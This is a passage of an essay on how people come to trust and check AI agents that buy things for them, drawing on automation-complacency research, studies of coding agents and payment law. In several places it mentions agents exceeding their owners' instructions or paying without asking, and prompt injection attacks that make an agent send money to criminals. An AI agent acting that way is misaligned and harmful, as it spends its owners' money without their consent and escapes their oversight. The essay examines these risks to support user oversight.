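Other experiments suggest that people overreact to a machine's mistakes. In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) asked participants to bet on forecasts by a statistical model or by a person. In their first study, 361 people played an admissions officer and predicted how well business students had done compared with their classmates. Some first saw 15 of the model's forecasts with the true results, some made 15 forecasts themselves and saw the results, some did both, and a control group did neither. All then chose whether their own forecasts or the model's would determine their bonus for the next 10 students, which paid a dollar for each forecast close enough to the truth.

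The model missed by about 23 percentile points on average, while participants missed by about 27, and betting on the model would have earned $1.78 on average instead of $1.38. Yet people who had seen its forecasts were much less likely to choose it. The result held in further studies, including ones where people predicted the number of airline passengers in each American state and made nearly twice as much error as the model. Across the five studies, 83 percent of those who saw both sets of forecasts saw the model do better, and they were still among the least likely to bet on it.

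The confidence ratings suggest why. On a five-point scale, the control group in the first study rated its confidence in the model at 3.04 and in its own forecasts at 2.70, while people who had seen only the model's forecasts rated their confidence in the model at 2.49. Seeing their own mistakes did not reduce people's confidence in themselves by a statistically significant amount. When people were equally confident in both, most still chose the human forecaster.

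Several findings count against concluding from this evidence that a phone agent would lose its users after its first mistake. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2016), Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey later showed that people will use an imperfect algorithm if they can adjust its forecasts even slightly. A phone owner who can edit the cart has that kind of control, at least until the payment goes through.

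People can also lose trust quickly when they think they are relying on another person. Lee and See describe a pasteurization experiment by Lewandowsky and colleagues in which an automatic controller ran the pump, but some participants believed another person was running it. When performance declined, trust dropped quickly whether participants believed a person or a machine was in control. In Jieun Lee's experiments, failures had relatively small effects on trust in the plant, and trust recovered as people kept using the machine after it stopped failing.

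The forecasting task also differs from ordering lunch in how often people see errors. Nobody can predict a student's career exactly, so the model was wrong by some amount on almost every forecast, and participants saw every miss. A phone agent usually gets an order completely right. Algorithm aversion may therefore describe an owner whose third order goes wrong better than one whose first 50 orders are fine.

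### What 50 clean purchases can show

Most owners of a good agent will be in that second position. If an agent has a fixed, independent probability p of erring on each purchase, the chance that n purchases in a row are correct is (1 − p)ⁿ. For an agent that errs once in 100 purchases, the chance of 50 correct purchases in a row is 0.99⁵⁰, or about 61 percent. For one that errs once in 1,000, it is about 95 percent.

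| Purchases so far | No errors yet, if the agent errs once in 100 | No errors yet, if it errs once in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 99% |
| 50 | 61% | 95% |
| 100 | 37% | 90% |
| 300 | 5% | 74% |

One of these agents is ten times as likely as the other to make a mistake on a given purchase, but after 50 purchases most owners of either agent have seen no mistakes. Someone who started out thinking they were equally likely to have either agent should, after 50 purchases without a mistake, put the odds of having the better one at only about 3 to 2.

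Gathering more evidence can take years. To rule out an error rate of 1 in 100 with 95 percent confidence, an owner needs 299 purchases in a row without an error, which takes almost two years at three a week. To rule out 1 in 1,000 takes 2,995 purchases, or about 19 years. By then the company would have replaced the AI model many times, so most of the record would be about an agent that no longer exists.

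The calculation also holds only if the owner notices every error. If an agent errs once in 50 purchases and the owner catches half the errors, the agent appears to err once in 100. As the owner trusts the agent more and checks less, the apparent error rate can fall while the real one stays the same.

A single error, by contrast, is informative. If the two agents are equally likely at the start, an owner who has seen at least one error in 50 purchases should be 89 percent sure of having the worse one. Failures can therefore reasonably affect trust far more than successes do, although researchers often treat the difference as a flaw in human judgment. This doesn't justify the choice of participants who bet against a model they had watched win. About 5 percent of people with the better agent will see an error within 50 purchases by bad luck, and some of them may give up an agent they would have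 been better off keeping.

Experience alone is therefore likely to leave people badly calibrated about rare errors. Most will have seen none and may trust the agent too much, while the few who have seen one may trust it too little. Experience works much better for frequent mistakes. An agent that gets one order in five wrong has only about an 11 percent chance of getting ten in a row right, so most owners who check their orders would discover the problem within weeks.

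### What experienced users of a coding agent do

The best data on how reliance changes with experience come from programming rather than shopping. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analyzed how people use Claude Code, the AI company's agent for writing software. Users can approve each of the agent's actions or let it proceed without asking. New users let it take every action without asking in about 20 percent of sessions, while people with roughly 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40 percent.

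Experienced users interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 percent of turns, compared with 5 percent among people with about 10 sessions. In the summary of *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, Anthropic interprets this as a shift from reviewing each action to intervening when needed. Someone who approves every step has little reason to interrupt, because they can refuse the next step when the agent asks. The technology news site The Decoder was more cautious and reported that experienced users "don't intervene much more often". The increase is only about 4 percentage points, but it is hard to reconcile with the idea that experienced users stop paying attention.

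The longest stretches of uninterrupted work also grew, from under 25 minutes to over 45 in three months. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* suggests that more capable models were not the only cause, because the growth was smooth across model releases. The shift towards automatic approval was also gradual, which Anthropic took as a sign that trust built up steadily. But the company noted that Claude Code required manual approval by default, so some users may only have been changing the settings to suit themselves. Experienced users might also have been more trusting from the start, because people who distrust a coding agent are unlikely to use it 750 times.

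A product's defaults can change faster than users' trust in it. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, Anthropic announced a mode that lets Claude work longer without stopping for approval. The company reported that users had been approving 97 percent of permission prompts and suggested that reviewing them could become a habit. The approval rate alone doesn't show whether users were reviewing carefully, because careful users would also have approved about 97 percent of the requests if that share were harmless.

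The figures on approvals and interruptions don't show whether the programmers' trust was well calibrated, because they don't include how often the agent was wrong when nobody stopped it. Programmers also have better chances to learn than phone owners. Many of them can read the agent's work, run tests on it and restore an earlier version of the code, whereas a person answering email while an agent buys groceries may see only the final cart. Phone owners might come to approve more, as the programmers did, without also interrupting more.

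### A fourth prediction

Besides the three predictions from Parasuraman and Riley, Lee and See's account suggests a fourth, that trust earned on easy, reversible steps will carry over to payment. An owner who has watched an agent find restaurants and fill carts for two months would become more willing to let it pay, even though those tasks give little or no evidence of how it handles payments.

Owners have few ways to judge an agent's risky steps separately from its harmless ones. They see one assistant with one name, and its notifications look much the same whether it has planned a trip or is about to pay for one. The steps they can observe are mostly harmless, so most of the experience that changes their trust comes from those steps. Someone might well turn on Doubao's password-free payment for taxi rides because the agent has been good at planning routes.

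The pasteurization experiments provide evidence against the prediction. When one automatic controller developed a fault, the operators in Lee and Moray's experiments did not lose trust in similar controllers that worked independently. Muir and Moray found the same. People can evidently have different levels of trust in different functions, even within one plant.

The plant, however, made it easy to limit distrust to the controller that failed, because each controller had its own switch and visible results. Lee and See note that how specific trust is depends on the information people receive and on their goals. The finding also doesn't rule out the prediction that trust spreads after successes, since trust and distrust may not spread in the same way.

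The prediction allows people to remain warier of payments than of other tasks, as long as they become less wary of payments as the agent's harmless successes add up. It would fail if people whose agents had long filled carts without problems remained as reluctant as new users to let the agent pay, or checked its payments just as closely. A fair test would vary people's experience with the reversible steps while giving them all the same experience with payment. Otherwise, nobody could tell whether people trusted the agent to pay because of how it had handled the reversible steps or because of how it had handled payments.

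## How irreversible is a payment made by an agent, and how much checking does it deserve?

Owners can often get back some or all of the money an agent spends, depending on what it buys, how it pays and how soon they notice a mistake. The amount they can't recover largely determines how carefully they should check a purchase, and therefore how much trust in the agent is too much.

### From a full cart to an instant transfer

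An item in a cart is almost completely reversible, provided the owner notices the mistake before paying.

Owners can also reverse a purchase from a shop that accepts returns, but seldom for free. Suppose the agent orders a $40 sweater in the wrong size, and the owner spends $6 on postage and half an hour on packing and queueing. If their time is worth $20 an hour, the mistake costs them $16.

A payment for a cooked meal is harder to reverse. The restaurant may cancel an order before the kitchen starts on it, but afterwards it can't resell the food and has little reason to refund an order that it filled correctly. The phone's owner can still eat the meal, so the loss may be smaller than the price. A non-refundable train ticket for the wrong day is usually worth nothing. A mistake can also cost more than the purchase, as when a $30 taxi to the wrong terminal makes the owner miss a flight.

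Instant bank transfers are among the hardest payments to reverse, because the money may reach the other account before the sender reconsiders. Payment firms in Britain may now delay a transfer for up to 72 hours, according to HM Treasury's *Modernising Payment Services Regulation Consultation* (2026), but only if they have reasonable grounds to suspect that a fraudster has tricked the customer into paying. This power would seldom help an owner whose agent sent the rent to someone with a name similar to the landlord's.

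Many mistakes become harder to undo with time, and the owner of an agent that works in the background may notice them late. An owner who approves a dinner order and goes back to email may discover the wrong dish only when it arrives. But payments, unlike sent messages, come with procedures for refunds and disputes.

### Did the owner authorize it?

American law protects bank customers best against unauthorized payments. If they notify the bank in time, they typically lose at most $50 on a credit card and $500 on a debit card, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's guide to purchases by agents, *The Next AI Frontier* (2025).

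Google intends for the owner to review the cart and tap the payment button. An owner who does this has authorized the payment, even if they overlooked a mistake by the agent. Authorization is less clear when the agent pays by itself.

Regulation E, which implements the Electronic Fund Transfer Act of 1978, contains the main rules for debit cards and other electronic transfers from a consumer's account. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a federal regulator, publishes it with an official commentary. Under the CFPB's *§ 1005.2 Definitions*, a transfer is unauthorized only if someone other than the consumer initiated it without actual authority and the consumer received no benefit from it. The definition excludes transfers by anyone the consumer gave the card, code or other means of access, unless the consumer has told the bank that this person no longer has permission.

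Under the commentary, a consumer is "fully liable" when a family member or co-worker does more than the consumer allowed. If someone lends their brother a debit card to buy milk and he buys a television, the bank doesn't have to refund the television.

Software doesn't fit neatly into this scheme, because the regulation defines a person as a human being or an organization and does not mention AI agents. A bank could treat the agent as the owner's tool, in which case the owner initiated the payment. Or it could attribute the agent's actions to the company that runs it, which would put that company in the position of the brother with the card. The owner would probably bear the loss either way.

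The law firm Goodwin reaches much the same conclusion in *Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026), which describes the question between customer and bank as "largely settled". If a consumer gives an agent the credentials to make payments, the law presumes that a transfer is authorized, even if the agent goes beyond what the consumer intended.

Banks' representatives sound less certain. After a symposium on the subject, the Consumer Bankers Association concluded that existing rules "have an uncertain application to agentic payments". In an exchange published by Rep. Bill Foster's office, Paige Pidano Paridon of the Bank Policy Institute, a lobby group, urged regulators and Congress to consider what happens if an agent makes a payment without authorization.

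In Google's version, the delivery app holds the card details, and the owner is meant to make the payment. If Gemini paid anyway, the owner could argue, unlike the owner of the borrowed debit card, that they never gave it the means to pay, let alone the authority. The bank could reply that the owner gave Gemini control of an app with a saved card. An owner who ate the sandwich would also struggle to show that they received no benefit.

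Fraud is different. The CFPB's *Electronic Fund Transfers FAQs* gives as one example of an unauthorized transfer a payment that a fraudster makes with a consumer's mobile wallet after hacking into the phone. A prompt injection attack that makes the agent send money to a criminal looks similar, but the criminal may never gain access to the phone or the account. The CFPB also wrote its answer in 2021, before such agents were on sale.

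The distinction matters to a careless owner. According to the CFPB, negligence cannot increase a consumer's liability for an unauthorized transfer, even if the consumer wrote the PIN on the card. By that reasoning, an owner who never opened the cart would be as protected as one who read every line. If the payment counts as authorized, however, neither owner has this protection.

Customers have less protection when they pay by wire transfer than by card. Goodwin explains that if a bank and its customer have agreed on a commercially reasonable security procedure and the bank follows it in good faith, a payment generally binds the customer even if nobody authorized it. An agent that can wire money therefore deserves closer checking than one that can spend the same amount on a card.

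### Banks that put it in writing

Wells Fargo added a section on outside AI agents to its online banking agreement on November 24 (PYMNTS, *Wells Fargo Tells Customers They Are Responsible for AI Agents*, 2026). Under the text quoted in Faisal's *Wells Fargo's New Rule* (2026), an agent's instructions "are deemed to have been initiated and authorized directly by you". Colliander reports in *Bankerna* (2026) that several of the largest American banks have tightened their terms while building their own AI assistants.

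Wells Fargo's section covers its online, mobile and business banking services. It would apply to an agent that opens the banking app, but less obviously to one that buys lunch through DoorDash with a Wells Fargo card.

A bank also can't override Regulation E by contract, because, as the CFPB points out, the Electronic Fund Transfer Act forbids any agreement that waives a consumer's rights under it. Wells Fargo's clause therefore changes little for these transfers if the law already treats an agent's mistake as authorized, and it can't remove the consumer's protection if the law doesn't. Regulators are examining whether banks' policies on agents are unfair, according to PYMNTS's *Regulators Take Closer Look at Banks’ Agentic AI Policies* (2026).

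### Disputing the wrong T-shirt

Credit cards offer another way to recover the money. They fall under a separate set of rules, Regulation Z, which treats a payment as authorized if whoever initiated it had actual, implied or apparent authority. Goodwin thinks this arguably covers an agent that exceeds its instructions. But a cardholder can also dispute a charge for goods or services that they did not accept or that the seller did not deliver as agreed. If the dispute succeeds, the merchant bears the loss in practice rather than the bank.

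That right covers a shop's mistakes better than an agent's. If the agent orders a red T-shirt and the shop sends a red T-shirt, the shop has delivered what it agreed to, even if the owner wanted another color. Goodwin expects some customers who are simply unhappy with the agent's choice to claim a failure of delivery.

The evidence may not settle a dispute over an agent's purchase. Serge Elkiner of the payment service Paze described to Payments Dive a customer who asks for a navy blue T-shirt and gets a red one. Neither the bank nor the shop has a record of that customer ordering it. PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers' Instructions* (2026) similarly reports that a bank may see what an agent spent but not what the shopper authorized.

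A dispute can depend on the terms the agent saw as well as the customer's instructions, so a record of the instructions alone would not be enough. *Get In, Decide, Prove* (2026), a study of how merchants' websites handle agents, found a case in which only the agent had recorded those terms. Payment protocols can preserve what the person authorized, but they sign the transaction, not the decision that led to it.

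Even with a complete record, people can disagree about what the user asked for. Goodwin gives the example of an agent that books a connecting flight exactly as instructed but leaves the passenger only an hour to clear customs and recheck bags. The passenger never mentioned connection times, but could reasonably say that the request included a usable ticket.

Card companies are beginning to fill these gaps for agents they recognize. Visa requires companies that offer agent payments to register, verify the user's instruction and keep records, according to Goodwin. Worldpay's *Agentic commerce liability is still being written* reports that American Express has promised to back purchases by registered agents. A GUI agent that taps through an ordinary shopping app may not be covered, because its order can look just like one from the owner.

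### Consent in Britain and the European Union

The law firm Ashurst explains that under PSD2, the EU's payment services directive, a payment is authorized only if the payer has consented to it. Someone who asks an agent to "order dinner for two" has consented to some purchase, but perhaps not to a $200 tasting menu.

Britain has similar rules in its Payment Services Regulations 2017. Malcolm Dowden of the law firm Pinsent Masons thinks the core issue arises when an agent's payment goes beyond what the payer authorized, either because the AI hallucinated or because it pursued its goal too far. Solicitors Journal's *Agentic AI and the rewiring of payment regulation* notes that no specific guidance covers liability when an agent helps initiate a payment, for instance if it orders too much or pays the wrong merchant.

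In its July 2026 consultation, HM Treasury noted that the UK's 2017 regulations predate the development of AI and asked whether their provisions on consent and liability need updating. It has also named uncertainty about liability as a barrier to adoption, according to Ashfords' *When an AI agent makes the wrong payment, who carries the loss?*. The EU has provisionally agreed on new payment rules.

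Shoppers who buy through an agent keep their ordinary rights against the seller. Britain's competition authority confirmed in March that existing consumer law applies to these purchases, according to The Payments Association's *Agentic commerce in UK retail*. But those rights may be little help if the shop did nothing wrong, as with the red T-shirt.

### What Google accepts responsibility for

Google makes the user responsible for Gemini's mistakes, including unexpected purchases, so an owner who can't recover the money from the bank or the shop may not get it from Google either. Google advises people to give Gemini only tasks they are comfortable with.

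Goodwin sees more legal risk in disputes between users and agent providers than in disputes with banks, because the payment statutes don't settle what a provider owes its user. Courts would have to decide case by case, looking at what the user said, how the agent interpreted it and what records exist. If an agent paid without asking, its user might cite the promise on Google's store page, and Google could cite its help page. Hardly any users would think a payment for an ordinary lunch was worth disputing.

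In practice, owners should expect to pay for most mistakes that the seller won't refund, so their best protection is to catch a mistake before the agent pays.

### When a check pays for itself

Checking takes time, and no sensible owner would spend ten minutes protecting a cup of coffee. A simple rule is to check when

d × p × L > c,

where p is the chance that the purchase is wrong, L is the loss that the owner could not recover, d is the chance that a check catches the error, and c is the cost of checking.

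Without a check, mistakes cost the owner p × L per purchase on average. A check prevents a fraction d of that loss, so it saves d × p × L. It is worth making if it costs less than that.

Suppose an agent gets 2 percent of orders wrong, a wrong order costs $30, and carefully reviewing the checkout page catches 80 percent of errors. The review saves an average of 0.8 × 0.02 × $30, or 48 cents, per order. If it takes 20 seconds and the owner values their time at $20 an hour, it costs about 11 cents, so it is worth doing.

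A distracted owner who catches only 20 percent of errors saves 12 cents, barely more than the 11 cents' worth of attention that the same 20 seconds take. That owner would do better to look carefully. Even if this took twice as long, it would save another 36 cents for another 11 cents of attention.

If a better agent gets only 0.2 percent of orders wrong, carefully checking the $30 order saves less than 5 cents on average, which isn't worth the time. Checking a $600 non-refundable ticket bought by the same agent saves an average of 96 cents. Someone who checks the agent's plane tickets but not its lunch orders may therefore be acting consistently.

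These error rates are only illustrations. The table shows how large the unrecoverable loss must be before a 20-second check is worthwhile.

| Agent's error rate | Careful check (catches 80%) | Distracted check (catches 20%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 50 | $7 | $28 |
| 1 in 500 | $69 | $278 |

For losses between $7 and $69, whether a careful owner should check a payment depends on which of the two agents they have, and they learn that only slowly from experience. Many meals, rides and grocery orders fall in that range. Above $69, the uncertainty matters less because payments by either agent deserve a check.

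The rule also helps the owner decide when to look. Mistakes in a cart cost nothing until the owner pays, so one check just before payment can replace many earlier ones. Watching a three-minute, $30 order from start to finish would cost $1 of the owner's time, but at a 2 percent error rate, catching every mistake would save only 60 cents on average. By this measure, Google's advice to monitor tasks is sensible for an ordinary lunch order if it means reading the checkout page, but excessive if it means watching the live view.

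### Too much trust, too little trust

The rule defines misuse and disuse more precisely. An owner misuses the agent by skipping a check that would have been worth the effort. Making a check that isn't worth the effort is mild disuse, and refusing to use a worthwhile agent at all is more serious disuse.

The cost of misplaced trust depends on what the owner does as a result. With the $30 order, an owner who believes the worse agent is as good as the better one will skip the check and lose about 37 cents per order on average. An owner who makes the opposite mistake will check needlessly and lose about 6 cents.

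But suppose the better agent saves two minutes of tapping, worth 67 cents. Its mistakes cost 6 cents per order on average, even if the owner never checks. Someone who refuses to use it therefore gives up about 61 cents each time, more than the over-trusting owner loses. (This ignores the mistakes people make when ordering by hand.)

Over-trust becomes the more serious error as the stakes rise. If the worse agent buys $600 tickets, skipping a careful check costs almost $9.50 per ticket on average. Under-trust still wastes only the time the agent would have saved.

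Payment methods and product design can change the calculation. If the owner of a wrong $600 ticket has an even chance of a full refund, L falls to $300 and the value of a check halves. A spending cap can limit L, and a clearer checkout page can raise d. Owners seldom know these values precisely when a notification arrives, so the rule works better for judging habits than for calculating whether to check each payment.

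### Dread, other people and the pleasure of choosing

The rule counts only average losses and treats each check separately, so it leaves out what an owner learns from checking. Ten careful checks of a new agent may reveal that it often gets quantities wrong, which would help with every later order. Checking early can therefore be worthwhile even if the first few orders are too cheap to justify it on their own.

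The rule also assumes that errors are accidental. Prompt injection attacks might not target small and large purchases at random, since a criminal who can make an agent pay has a strong incentive to seek a large sum. An owner who estimates p from sandwich purchases could badly underestimate the risk for a bank transfer.

Many people would also dread a $600 loss more than the averages suggest. Under the rule, a 1-in-500 chance of losing $600 counts the same as a certain loss of $1.20, but someone with $700 left until payday has good reason to fear the first more. People may also regret a loss more if they never approved the purchase. Taking extra care for these reasons isn't necessarily under-trust, because the owner may judge the agent's error rate correctly but be less able to bear the loss.

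A mistaken payment can also harm other people. A successful dispute may return the owner's money but leave the restaurant to pay for a meal nobody wanted. A driver may wait at the wrong address. An owner who considers only their own loss will check less than they would if they counted everyone's.

Finally, some people want to choose for themselves. An agent that picks a good dinner has made no error, but its owner might have enjoyed reading the menu. Someone who likes choosing their own groceries can reasonably keep doing so, however reliable the agent becomes.

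## Do people who are busy with something else miss the agent's mistakes?

The checking rule is only useful if the owner is paying attention to the order, and people use a background agent so that they can do something else. Researchers call it complacency when people check automation too rarely to catch its failures, typically because they are busy with other tasks. A NASA manual for classifying aviation incidents, quoted in *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992), defined complacency as a kind of "self-satisfaction" based on "an unjustified assumption of satisfactory system state". This definition describes a state of mind, which is hard to establish after an incident, and doesn't show how many failures people miss.

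### Watching gauges while flying

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, measured how often people missed an automated system's failures. In two experiments, 40 people used a simple flight simulator on a PC for four 30-minute sessions. They kept a drifting target centered with a joystick and kept two fuel tanks at a set level by switching pumps on and off, while the automated system monitored four gauges for them.

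The 1992 report describes what appears to be the first of these experiments, which tested 24 adults. Sixteen times in each 10-minute block, the pointer on one of the gauges moved away from its normal position. Usually the automation detected the fault, turned on a red light and corrected it in four seconds. When the automation missed the fault, a green "OK" light stayed on, and the participant had to spot the pointer and press a key within 10 seconds.

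For some participants, the automation caught the same number of faults in every block, 14 of 16 for half of them and 9 of 16 for the other half. For the rest, it alternated between those two levels every 10 minutes. Everyone first practiced all three tasks by hand. The researchers then told them to concentrate on the joystick and fuel tasks, but warned them that the automation was not completely reliable and that they had to catch whatever it missed.

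The groups did not differ significantly in the first 10 minutes, but their results then diverged. After the fourth block, people whose automation kept changing were catching more than 80 percent of its failures, while people whose automation was constant still had a low detection rate. For the last 20 minutes, the researchers switched the automation off without warning, so participants had to catch every fault themselves. The constant group improved but still did worse than the other group.

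When the automation's reliability stayed constant, it made no significant difference whether that reliability was high or low. People whose automation missed 7 of 16 faults in every block did about as badly as those whose automation missed 2. Parasuraman and colleagues found this somewhat surprising, and it suggests that the automation's consistency mattered more than its quality.

When the gauges were the only task, people were very good at catching the failures, whether the automation's reliability was constant or changing. Constant reliability caused trouble only for people who had something else to do. The groups were small, but this is the most direct test of the first prediction, that busy users of a steadily reliable agent will miss its errors, because it varied both how busy people were and whether the automation's reliability changed.

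### Where attention goes

Participants in that experiment knew that the automation could fail, so their misses can't simply be due to a belief that it was perfect. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, explain complacency mainly by where people direct their attention when manual tasks compete with the automated task. A drifting target needs constant correction, and anyone can see when it is off-center. The automation usually handles the gauges, so people who check them usually find nothing to do.

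Skill doesn't seem to protect people much from complacency. Parasuraman and Manzey found it in experts as well as novices, and concluded that simple practice does not overcome it. They think automation bias, the habit of using the machine's output as a shortcut, relies on similar attention processes, and that neither training nor instructions can prevent it. This is a reason to doubt that Google's advice to "supervise closely" will work, since a footnote to an announcement is a much weaker prompt than a researcher's instructions at the start of an experiment.

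Competition for attention doesn't by itself explain why steady automation was worse than changing automation. The 1992 report explains the difference using the psychologist Ellen Langer's idea of premature cognitive commitment. People form a view of a device when they first encounter it, and later encounters that go the same way reinforce that view. Routine, repetition and extremes of workload encourage this. Automation that is good for 10 minutes and poor for the next 10 gives people less chance to settle on a view.

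Similarly, *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) reports that users of AI agents detected hidden defects more often right after a visible failure, but this advantage shrank if the agent did something correctly in between.

How much people notice may also depend on what the automation is doing. In another experiment in the 1992 report, the automation ran one of the three tasks at a time and occasionally behaved oddly. Participants noticed 50 percent of these oddities when it ran the joystick task, 40 percent when it watched the gauges, and 25 percent when it did the complex job of managing the fuel. Each task had just six participants, who reported from memory what they had noticed. If the pattern holds, an owner would be less likely to notice a mistake in a long grocery order than in a taxi booking.

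Busy people may also learn less about the automation. *How do humans learn about the reliability of automation?* (2024) suggests that busy operators may stop keeping track of how well it performs and fall back on their earlier judgment. This is conjecture, because the study's participants had only one task. If it is right, people would learn even less about a background agent than the number of orders it has handled suggests. Someone who was on a call during all 40 of an agent's orders might have much the same opinion of it afterwards as before.

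### Can it be sensible to look so seldom?

A person can miss a failure without being complacent, because some checks aren't worth making. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*, which develops a questionnaire on the subject, describes complacency as monitoring less often than some standard requires, with failures as a result. Researchers therefore need to know how often a person should have checked before they can call that person complacent.

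The 1993 experiment can be criticized because the researchers asked participants to concentrate on the other two tasks and didn't tell them how serious a missed gauge was compared with bad steering. Participants may have rarely looked at the gauges because they had sensibly decided that the gauges mattered less.

A rough calculation shows how strong this defense is. Each fault that the automation missed stayed on the screen for up to 10 seconds. With two such faults in 10 minutes, a glance at a random moment had at most about a 3 percent chance of finding one (20 seconds out of 600). With seven, the chance was at most about 12 percent.

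| Automation | Faults left to the participant per 10 minutes | Chance that a random glance finds one | Share of these faults caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant, good | 2 | 3% | Low |
| Constant, poor | 7 | 12% | Low |
| Changing | 2 and 7 in turn | 3% and 12% in turn | Over 80% after the fourth block |

Participants with constantly poor automation caught no larger a share of faults than those with constantly good automation. Participants whose automation varied in quality caught a much larger share than both groups, although their glances were less likely, on average, to find a fault than those of the group with poor automation. These results suggest that participants were not only avoiding pointless glances. If they had been, the group with constantly poor automation should have looked most often and caught the largest share of faults, because its glances were the most likely to find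 one.

People have an extra reason to check automation whose reliability changes, because they need to find out how reliable it currently is. That could justify some of the difference, but it doesn't explain why people with consistently poor automation caught so few faults.

Looking more often also seems to have interfered very little with the other tasks. Participants who caught more faults were no worse at steering or managing the fuel, so it is hard to argue that the others looked less in order to protect those tasks. However, twenty-four people are too few to rule out a small effect, and looking more often may have been tiring in a way the scores didn't reflect.

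In *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* (2004), Bagheri and Jamieson worked out the best way to divide attention in a flight simulation of this kind by assigning a penalty to each strategy. They then applied the model to data from an earlier experiment. The best strategy was the same however reliable the automation was. People with constant, highly reliable automation used a strategy with a higher penalty, which fits the idea that they were monitoring badly. But their monitoring became more efficient over time, which Bagheri and Jamieson consider inconsistent with complacency, presumably because growing complacency would have made it less efficient.

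People with steady automation monitored less well than they could have, but they may have been slow to find a good routine rather than careless. The reason makes little difference to what a user pays when an agent buys the wrong groceries, but it does affect the remedy. Someone who hasn't worked out when to check may benefit from better information, while a reminder to be careful would do little.

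### Arithmetic while an agent enters grades

In *Sidekick*, Chang, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied a modern version of the problem using an AI agent that operated a computer through its screen. Thirty participants, with an average age of about 23, imagined they were teaching assistants with an arithmetic assignment due. They added and subtracted two-digit numbers in a browser while the agent, working behind it, copied students' scores from a table into a spreadsheet.

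The agent ran on Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model from 2025. The researchers instructed it to fill three columns with 16 scores each, introducing two random errors into each column after filling it. Participants could look at the spreadsheet whenever they liked, pause the agent and correct its work.

Each session lasted eight minutes. A correct sum earned 1 point and a wrong one lost 1. A correct spreadsheet entry earned 3 points, because entering a score by hand took about three times as long as doing a sum, and a wrong entry lost 12. Blanks scored nothing. Participants learned their point total after each session, but it didn't affect their pay.

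The researchers chose the 12-point penalty after pilot tests. People overlooked the agent's errors when the penalty was smaller and were reluctant to use the agent when it was larger. Over-reliance and disuse both appeared in the same task, depending on the size of the penalty. Chang and colleagues mention this briefly and give no figures, so it only hints at how stakes affect people.

Each participant used the agent with three kinds of feedback, twice each:

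- In the chat version, the agent's messages appeared in an ordinary chat window behind the browser.
- The peripheral text version added a small window that stayed in view and summarized what the agent was doing. Its color never changed.
- The multimodal version, called Sidekick, had a window that also showed a small screenshot and changed color from green through yellow and orange to red as the agent ran into trouble. When participants returned to the spreadsheet, it gave them a spoken summary and a replay of the agent's actions.

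| Feedback | Errors left in the spreadsheet | Spreadsheet score | Looks at the agent's work, average length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 2.51 | 78.9 | 12.8 seconds |
| Peripheral text | 2.32 | 68.9 | 10.5 seconds |
| Multimodal | 1.31 | 98.4 | 8.6 seconds |

Participants left significantly fewer errors with the multimodal feedback than with chat or peripheral text. The small difference between those two could easily be due to chance, and so could the differences in how long people looked.

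Each session could contain up to six planted errors. But judging from the average scores, only about 39 of the 48 cells were full at the end of a chat session, so the agent often didn't finish the third column. If the agent made few mistakes of its own, people using the chat version probably left around half of the planted errors uncorrected.

Unlike the gauge experiment, this study had a scoring system that determines how much checking was worthwhile. One entry in eight was wrong, and correcting it gained 15 points, from minus 12 to plus 3. By the checking rule, looking at an entry was worth almost 2 points on average, or the time it takes to do about two sums. Comparing a number with a table should usually be quicker than that. Participants who wanted the best score should have checked every entry, although some may not have cared much about points that earned them nothing.

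Participants were still right to use the agent, because they averaged 148 points in total with the agent and the chat window, compared with 115 when working alone. People can lose points by checking an agent too little and still score well above what they would without it.

### The color that never changed

The peripheral text window was always visible but didn't help. One participant said its constant color "made it seem everything was fine". Another found it impossible to read the text while calculating. Android's notification chip doesn't show that an order is wrong either. An indicator that never changes may be worse than none if people take it as reassurance.

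Participants credited the changing colors for much of Sidekick's advantage, and 21 of the 30 said the colors made the agent's state clear. But the window turned yellow only after more than three unsuccessful actions in a row, so it might well have stayed green while the agent entered two wrong scores. The summaries and replays may have helped participants find the planted errors more than they realized.

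Participants' ratings of their trust in the system, and of their confidence that they had completed both tasks accurately, were similar across the three versions on a five-point scale, although they left nearly twice as many errors with chat as with Sidekick. Chang and colleagues suggest that trust stayed similar because the planted errors showed everyone that the agent was imperfect. Participants did rate Sidekick higher for letting them notice errors in time, so they had some sense of the difference. Even so, asking phone owners how much they trust an agent would be a poor way to find out how many of its mistakes they miss.

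Participants checked on the agent often but still left wrong scores behind. Whichever feedback they had, they switched tasks about 12 or 13 times in eight minutes and looked for around 10 seconds at a time, so the errors were not due to ignoring the agent. People can inspect an agent's work and fail to see what is wrong with it, which is a different problem from complacency.

The study can't fully test the first prediction because everyone did arithmetic in every session. We don't know how many errors the same people would have caught with nothing else to do. The agent's error rate also never varied. The results show that busy people leave errors in an agent's work and that better feedback reduces them, but only the gauge experiment shows that being busy was part of the cause.

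### A wait of about 75 seconds

Sidekick's participants had to do arithmetic, but Pu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave*, studied what people choose to do while an agent works. They first interviewed 12 employees of a large technology company, nearly all of whom used AI agents several times a day. Ten said they often watched the agent to catch mistakes, and one had stopped an agent that was "looking at the wrong folder". But watching felt like a waste of time, and many couldn't follow what the agent was doing. One interviewee who couldn't evaluate its work said, "I basically trust it."

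Eleven of the 12 also switched to other work while they waited, and seven turned to their phones or social media. They found it hard to decide between watching and leaving because they couldn't predict how long the agent would take. One interviewee often didn't notice when the agent finished, even while watching for it.

The researchers then asked 16 people to make short videos or build simple web tools with an agent, and encouraged them to behave as they normally would during the waits. With the ordinary interface, the median wait lasted 76 seconds. Participants left the agent's browser tab in 26 of 56 waits and spent 35 percent of the waiting time on other tabs. They answered messages, read email, looked at lunch menus and shopped for presents. One participant picked up a phone instead of switching tabs, to keep the agent in sight.

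Even those who left kept returning to check on the agent, because it might finish, get stuck or ask a question at any moment. Pu and colleagues call this divided monitoring, which means trying to keep track of two things at once instead of leaving one and going back to it later. One participant described it as "constantly checking" and said "your vigilance is everywhere".

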